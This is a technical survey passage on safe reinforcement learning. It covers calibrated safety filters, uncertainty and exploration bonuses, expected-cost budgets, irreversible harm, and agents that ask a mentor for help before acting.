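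Conformal calibration makes the correction with a guarantee. A designer collects runs that ended in failure and scores each one with the safety filter, which blocks actions it considers dangerous. The designer then sets the filter's threshold low enough that a new failure of the same kind gets through with at most a chosen probability. With n failures, the smallest probability that can be guaranteed is 1/(n + 1). *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates the filter of a robot pouring from a bottle that may or may not contain rice, using 50 recorded spills, which can support a guarantee of about 2%. A guarantee of 0.1% would take 999 failures, which is feasible for rice spills but not for crashes outside a simulator.

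The guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms. After calibration, a filter using only a colour camera let the robot pour from an empty bottle, which is harmless, in 18% of runs, while a filter that also used other sensors let it do so in 60%. Calibration thus makes a poor model safe mainly by making the filter block many actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) found that how often a filter blocks actions depends on what safety information the model's internal state keeps. Of three designs, the filter with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions at the same guaranteed level, and its robot reached the most goals.

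The guarantee also holds only if new situations resemble the calibration data. A learning agent keeps changing its policy to reach new situations, and the filter also changes the agent's behaviour. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which adjusts a filter during operation according to the model's recent prediction errors, notes that its theorem can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres.

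### The television that never gets boring

Uncertainty estimates can also mislead by measuring the wrong kind of uncertainty. Some agents get an exploration bonus for prediction error, so they seek out what they predict badly. Such an agent may never stop watching a television that shows random static, because it can never predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

If the television is a single dot that is on or off at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. A bonus based on disagreement between networks shrinks as they see more data. If five networks each learn from their own 100 frames, they all predict something close to 0.5, and the variance between their predictions is about 0.0025. After 10,000 frames each, the variance is about 0.000025, and the bonus nearly disappears. Liu, Peng and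 colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, give this as a main reason to use disagreement as the bonus, although none of their experiments isolates the problem. With a full screen of static, the networks may keep disagreeing about the next frame, because every frame is an image they have never seen.

Confusing randomness with ignorance also makes an uncertainty penalty too cautious. An agent that penalized randomness as if it were ignorance would avoid the icy patch forever, even if the average harm from crossing were well below the safety limit, because more data would never reduce the penalty.

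Separating the two requires a network that can report randomness honestly, and training can easily spoil this. In the robot ensemble, each member outputs a mean μ and a spread s, draws a random prediction from them, and learns from its squared error. On average that error is

(μ − y)² + s²

where y is the true outcome. The loss is smallest at s = 0 no matter how random the world is, so the spread shrinks towards zero during training. In that system only the disagreement reaches the policy, so the mistake does no harm there. An agent that is meant to be careful about chance, like the one that Vlastelica and colleagues describe, would see no chance to be careful about.

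### One signal for exploring and for filtering

SOMBRL, whose agent maximises r + λσ in the average model, shows that an optimistic agent can learn well with an imperfect σ. Sukhija and colleagues prove their regret bound for Gaussian processes that satisfy the usual norm assumption, with a λ that grows with the amount there is to learn. In practice they tune λ automatically and, for most tasks, take σ from an ensemble. On the real car, the same learner without the λσ bonus succeeded in only one of five attempts and learned to stay still in the others. On camera tasks the bonus usually made little difference, but it helped a lot when rewards were rare or large actions were penalised.

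They suggest that their bounds could also serve safe reinforcement learning. The same mathematics applies, since c + λσ can bound the true cost from above just as r + λσ bounds the true return, and SOOPER's handover test uses a cost of this form. But a λ chosen for good exploration isn't guaranteed to make c + λσ an upper bound.

Liu, Peng and colleagues train five small networks alongside a world model and use the networks' disagreement, u, both to encourage exploration and to filter out unreliable simulated runs. They add u to the reward as a bonus. A simulated step counts as risky if its u is more than two standard deviations above the recent average at that depth in the simulation, and the agent discards a run if at least a quarter of its steps are risky (four in a run of 16). Disagreement grows as a simulation gets longer, and a version with a single average for all depths did worse.

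The bonus and the filter don't cancel, because the filter removes only runs that are unusually uncertain for much of their length. A run that briefly enters unknown territory is kept and receives its bonus. The filter would discard exactly the same runs if every u were multiplied by ten, so it is robust to the kind of error that Singh found. But because it only compares runs with each other, it can't detect a model that is bad everywhere.

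Each part of the method improved on DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent, and the combination did best. In a driving simulator, the full method travelled 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, though the two are about equal per metre if crash intensity is a total for the episode. The higher figure is unsurprising because the agent has no cost signal. Discarding unreliable simulations protects the learning process, but the bonus still sends the car to places the model predicts poorly.

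### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, drop σ altogether. They train the world model itself to be slightly too hopeful, following an idea from 1980s control theory. Besides fitting the data, the model p gets credit for predicting outcomes that earn reward. In the basic form it maximises

α·R(π, p) + (average log-probability that p gives to the observed transitions)

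where R(π, p) is the reward that the policy would earn if p were true, and α sets the degree of optimism.

The model is still most optimistic where data are scarce. Suppose a door has opened in 2 of every 10 tries, and the reward for an open door times α is 0.5. If all the data come from this door, the model's estimate of its chance of opening rises from 0.20 to 0.31. If only a tenth of the data come from it, the evidence has a tenth of the weight, and the estimate rises to 0.85.

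The method adds about 20% to DreamerV3's training time. On Atari100K, a set of 26 video games with only about two hours of play allowed on each, it raised the average score from 97% to 153% of the human level. Nearly all of that gain, about 54 points, comes from two games, Krull and Up N Down. On Krull the median run got worse, so the higher average there must come from a few very good runs. The method also improved results on several tasks with rare rewards, such as the game Private Eye. The theory requires α to shrink over time, but Mete and colleagues kept it at 0.0001 throughout, and they have no convergence proof for the version with neural networks.

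These methods don't use a cost signal, and adding one would be awkward. A model that leans towards rewarding outcomes may well predict a dry floor where the floor is wet, so its cost predictions are especially unsuitable for a safety test. These methods also provide no uncertainty estimate σ to add as a penalty.

One could train a second copy of the model that leans towards high cost. Mete and colleagues show that their kind of optimism is another form of planning with the best model in a confidence set, so the second copy would act like a worst-case model. But α fixes the size of that set only indirectly. Suppose an accident costs 100 and an action makes up a share f of the data without a single accident. The second copy would then put its risk at

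1 − f/(100α)

or at zero if that is negative. For an action tried 10 times in 1,000 steps, f is 0.01, and with α = 0.0001 the predicted risk is zero. Ten tries without an accident are still consistent, at the 95% level, with a true risk of 26%. Doubling α raises the predicted risk to 50%. The formula also depends on the action's share of the data and not on how often the agent has tried it, so 10,000 tries in a million steps would give the same answer as 10 in a thousand.

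A safety constraint would therefore need a basis outside the optimistic model, such as a separate ensemble for costs whose scale someone has checked, a slope limit like LoSBO's, or a threshold calibrated on recorded failures. SAILR's comparison with a backup policy is another option, although errors in its risk estimate weaken its guarantee too.

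## The first safe policy and harms that cannot be undone

Better uncertainty estimates can't help an agent with its first action, because it has no data to estimate anything from. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which.

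Suppose the agent chooses the left action with probability p. It ends up in Hell with probability p if left leads there, and with probability 1 − p if right does. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding Hell in both worlds. If there are ten actions and only one is safe, the risk in the worst world is at least 90%. Pessimism doesn't help, because both worlds are in the confidence set, so the worst case for either action is Hell and a pessimistic agent rejects both.

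Plaut and colleagues group approaches to irreversible harm by whether they assume that every mistake is recoverable, give the agent knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help. The recoverability assumption can be hard to spot. Some definitions of regret compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so an agent in Hell incurs no regret, since every action there is equally bad.

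### Where a first safe policy comes from

Most of the safe methods described so far combine resets with advance knowledge. An earlier paper by Plaut and co-authors, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), notes that such results typically assume the agent knows a strictly safe policy, is periodically reset, and observes the safety costs. The methods differ in the form of the advance knowledge.

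DOPE and OptPess-LP need a baseline policy and its expected cost. If the system already exists, an operator can measure that cost by running the baseline, but this is slow when the harm is rare. To be 95% confident that the baseline causes an accident in at most 1% of episodes, the operator has to see 299 episodes in a row without an accident. For a limit of 0.01%, the operator needs about 30,000.

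SafeOpt and ActSafe need only a safe seed, meaning at least one setting or policy within the limit, and they don't need to know its cost. But the seed must also be below the limit, because under ActSafe's original rule a seed exactly at the limit can never add a neighbouring policy to the safe set.

Wendl and colleagues describe two sources for SOOPER's fallback. One is a simulator with a known bound u on its error, so that the real next state always lies within u of the simulated one. The designer then looks for a policy that meets the budget in every world the bound allows. If a simulated car's position can be off by 1 centimetre per step, braking takes 30 steps and the errors simply add up, the policy has to brake 30 centimetres earlier than it would in the simulator. The weak point is u, because engineers estimate it by comparing the simulator with the real machine, and they can compare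 only the manoeuvres that somebody has been willing to try.

The other source is recorded data, with a penalty like MOPO's for leaving the region the recordings cover. This approach needs no simulator, but it relies on uncertainty estimates that can be far too small. The measured baseline is the easiest of the four kinds of knowledge to check, because checking it only requires running a policy people already use.

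### ActSafe's warm-up

ActSafe's theorem assumes a safe seed, but its camera-based agents start without one. As, Sukhija and colleagues therefore suspend the safety budget for the first 200,000 steps (200 episodes). They argue that a randomly initialised network can't be safe without prior knowledge, and that a warm-up provides that knowledge without tying the method to one task. The warm-up makes up less than 5% of the data and is the same for every algorithm in the comparison. It mimics a robot's initial practice under supervision.

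This is a good defence of the comparison between algorithms, but a weaker description of how someone would use ActSafe on a real machine. The car in SOOPER's hardware test took 60 steps a second, so at that rate 200,000 steps are about 56 minutes of driving by a controller that starts out knowing nothing about obstacles. A supervisor could make the crashes less damaging by using foam obstacles, but the model would then learn how the car behaves around foam rather than around the real obstacles.

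The warm-up also prevents the camera experiments from testing the theorem's central claim, which is safety from the first episode. They test whether an agent that already has a reasonable model stays near the budget.

Starting from recorded data doesn't remove the problem, because someone had to collect the data. SOOPER's offline test began with two million recorded steps, ten times as many as ActSafe's warm-up used, and it measured only the violations that happened afterwards.

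### An average, a ban and a level of confidence

DOPE, ActSafe and SOOPER limit the expected cost of an episode, while SafeOpt and SafeMDP prohibit every step that crosses a safety threshold. Both kinds of guarantee come with a probability of 1 − δ, which is how confident the designer can be that the guarantee holds for the whole run.

ActSafe's theorem means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d. It doesn't limit the probability that a single episode exceeds d to δ. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between routes with costs of 1.2 and 0 meets a budget of 0.6 in expectation, but exceeds it in about half of its episodes, however small δ is.

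A designer can make δ very small with only a modest increase in data, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the three-state problem from Bura and colleagues, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises L from 30.6 to 52.2, so intervals of the same width need about 1.7 times as much data. But δ covers only errors caused by random variation in the data, not those caused by a wrong kernel or an ensemble whose members share a mistake.

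A ban on unsafe steps is the strictest of the three, but when outcomes are random, an agent can usually satisfy it only with some probability, and small risks add up. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one accident is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000.

### What a budget of 25 allows

ActSafe gives a cost of 1 per collision as an example of how a designer might define cost. On that scale, the usual Safety-Gym budget of 25 lets a robot hit something an average of 25 times per episode, or once every 40 steps. ActSafe's agents train for 4,800 episodes after the warm-up, so the budget would permit 120,000 collisions in that time. Because the budget limits only the average, a robot could also touch nothing for 39 episodes and then incur a cost at all 1,000 steps of the 40th.

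If a collision destroys the robot, an episode can contain at most one collision. The episode's total cost is then at most 1, so a budget of 25 permits a fatal crash in every episode. To limit crashes to one episode in 10,000, the designer would have to set the budget at 0.0001. The factor (H/ζ)², which measures how much extra data strict safety needs on the hardest problems, would then rise from at least 1,600 to at least 10¹⁴.

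Such a small budget is also hard to monitor. After each round of training, As, Sukhija and colleagues estimate the policy's cost from 50 episodes. About 61% of those checks would miss an accident that happens in 1% of episodes.

Giving serious harms a higher cost helps, but it doesn't forbid them. In one ActSafe test, a simulated humanoid robot crosses a field of poles and incurs a cost of 1 for each pole it hits and 1 for falling, so a fall counts the same as brushing against a pole. If a fall cost 1,000 instead, a budget of 25 would still allow the robot to fall in 2.5% of episodes.

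Irreversible harm is also a problem for the optimistic approach of counting violations. If the first of the corridor robot's 96 costly trips wrecks the robot, a bound on its total excess cost does not protect it.

### An agent that must try everything

A natural goal for a learning agent is to eventually act as well as possible in whatever world it faces. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this goal is dangerous when destruction is possible.

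The setting covers all computable environments, meaning worlds whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The agent is never reset, and no situation has to occur twice. A policy's value is the discounted average of its future rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This standard is lenient, because an agent in a trap can meet it by getting as much reward as the trap allows.

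The proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose the agent keeps passing a red button, presses it ten times and then never again. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never presses the button an eleventh time, so it sees the same things in both worlds. In the second world it passes up a value of 1 each time it walks past, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. But the second world is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. The same argument applies after any number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often.

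If each press has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 presses and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

The theorem assumes that the true world has no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. An agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward would have no reason to look for more. This assumption is mild, and the three agents that Cohen and colleagues describe as asymptotically optimal try everything even without it.

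The requirement to do well in every computable world matters much more. In a CMDP, the same action in the same state always has the same odds, so DOPE doesn't have to handle a world in which the eleventh press differs from the tenth. The safe methods in this report avoid the theorem by assuming more about the world and looking only for the best policy they can show to be safe. But assuming a simpler world isn't enough by itself. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for low regret in worlds without traps do fall into traps, such as a single fatal press, when there are some.

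The conclusion is also milder than the title suggests. A fence around a stairwell makes a fall inaccessible to a warehouse robot without harming it. Cohen and colleagues accept this for a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. That is plausible for an agent with many tools and much freedom, but less so for a machine with a narrow job. The theorem also gives no time limit. The agent may press the button more and more rarely, so a designer can't use the result to predict whether the danger will arrive in a week or after the machine has worn out.

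### What giving up that goal buys

An agent that doesn't have to be asymptotically optimal can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the date never comes. Early on, trying the second action is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it lowers the probability that the action will ever give a reward to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the familiar action, so an agent that maximises its expected reward stops trying for good. It may miss a reward of 1 forever, but it also avoids any risks that come with trying.

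Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same two guarantees, but Mentee maximises expected reward instead of worst-case reward and has no theorem about unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself when acting alone if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

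Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The other agents had no mentor, so the results are better evidence for the value of knowing where the traps are than for the value of Mentee's rule for asking.

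### Asking before the mistake

Mentee's guarantees hold only in the limit and don't specify how often it asks for help along the way. In some practical methods, the agent asks for help after something has gone wrong. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they couldn't leave alone, and to call for help if they entered one anyway, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. Their agents needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods. But calling for help afterwards works only if a person can repair the damage.

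Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. It has a single run of T steps with no resets, and there may be infinitely many states. It never observes a reward and learns only from the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. An ordinary prediction algorithm guesses the mentor's action, and the agent occasionally asks at random to keep the algorithm trained. The agent follows a guess only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a state within a distance ε of the current one. Otherwise, it asks.

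This check relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, its risk of catastrophe differs from the risk of the mentor's own choice in the current state by at most L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry similar cancer risks.

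Suppose one number describes the state and the run lasts a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm sets ε to 0.001 and the predictor makes about 32 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess that passes the check adds at most 0.001·L to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 0.03·L. For a longer run, the algorithm uses a smaller ε, and the total added risk shrinks towards zero even though the agent takes more steps.

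*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* had proved this safety result for a specific algorithm. The 2025 paper extends it to reward. If the agent goes astray with probability q and can lose at most 1 per step, it loses at most about q·T compared with a mentor who starts in the same place. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the number of questions grow no faster than

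T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to logarithms and other factors, where n is the number of dimensions of the state. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore goes to zero, but for large n it does so extremely slowly. The table leaves out all factors except the power of T.

| Dimensions of the state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
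| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These figures come from an upper bound, so an actual agent might ask fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial dataset could considerably reduce the number of questions. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which means always recognising an unfamiliar situation. An agent with a camera can't do that yet, for the same reasons that its uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

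The agent also copies the mentor's standard, good or bad. If the mentor takes the action that leads to Hell, the agent does too and incurs no regret. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy showing that the agent can do better in worlds with finitely many states. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can approach the best possible reward.

### One long run

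Wendl and colleagues leave unsolved the problem of learning from a single run without resets. This is hard for SOOPER partly because its handover test discounts the fallback's pessimistic cost by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, γᵗ is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. If the fallback then incurred the maximum cost of 1 at every later step, its total cost discounted from that point would be 100, but the test would add only 0.004. Late in a long run, the agent could therefore do almost anything as long as it had some budget left.

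Removing the discount causes the opposite problem. Over an endless run, any fallback with a small average cost has an infinite total cost, so the agent would fail the test on its first step. A limit on the average cost per step avoids both problems, but it would let years of careful driving make up for one fatal crash. For harms that can't be undone, the constraint should instead limit the probability of ever entering certain states.

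The fallback also has to do more in a single run than in an episode, because it must keep the agent safe indefinitely and not just until the reset. It could do this by returning the agent to its starting point, as Moldovan and Abbeel require of their explorer, which would replace the missing reset. But then the agent could never take a step that it can't reverse, even a harmless one. For example, a robot could not pour concrete, even safely, because it can't return the site to how it was.
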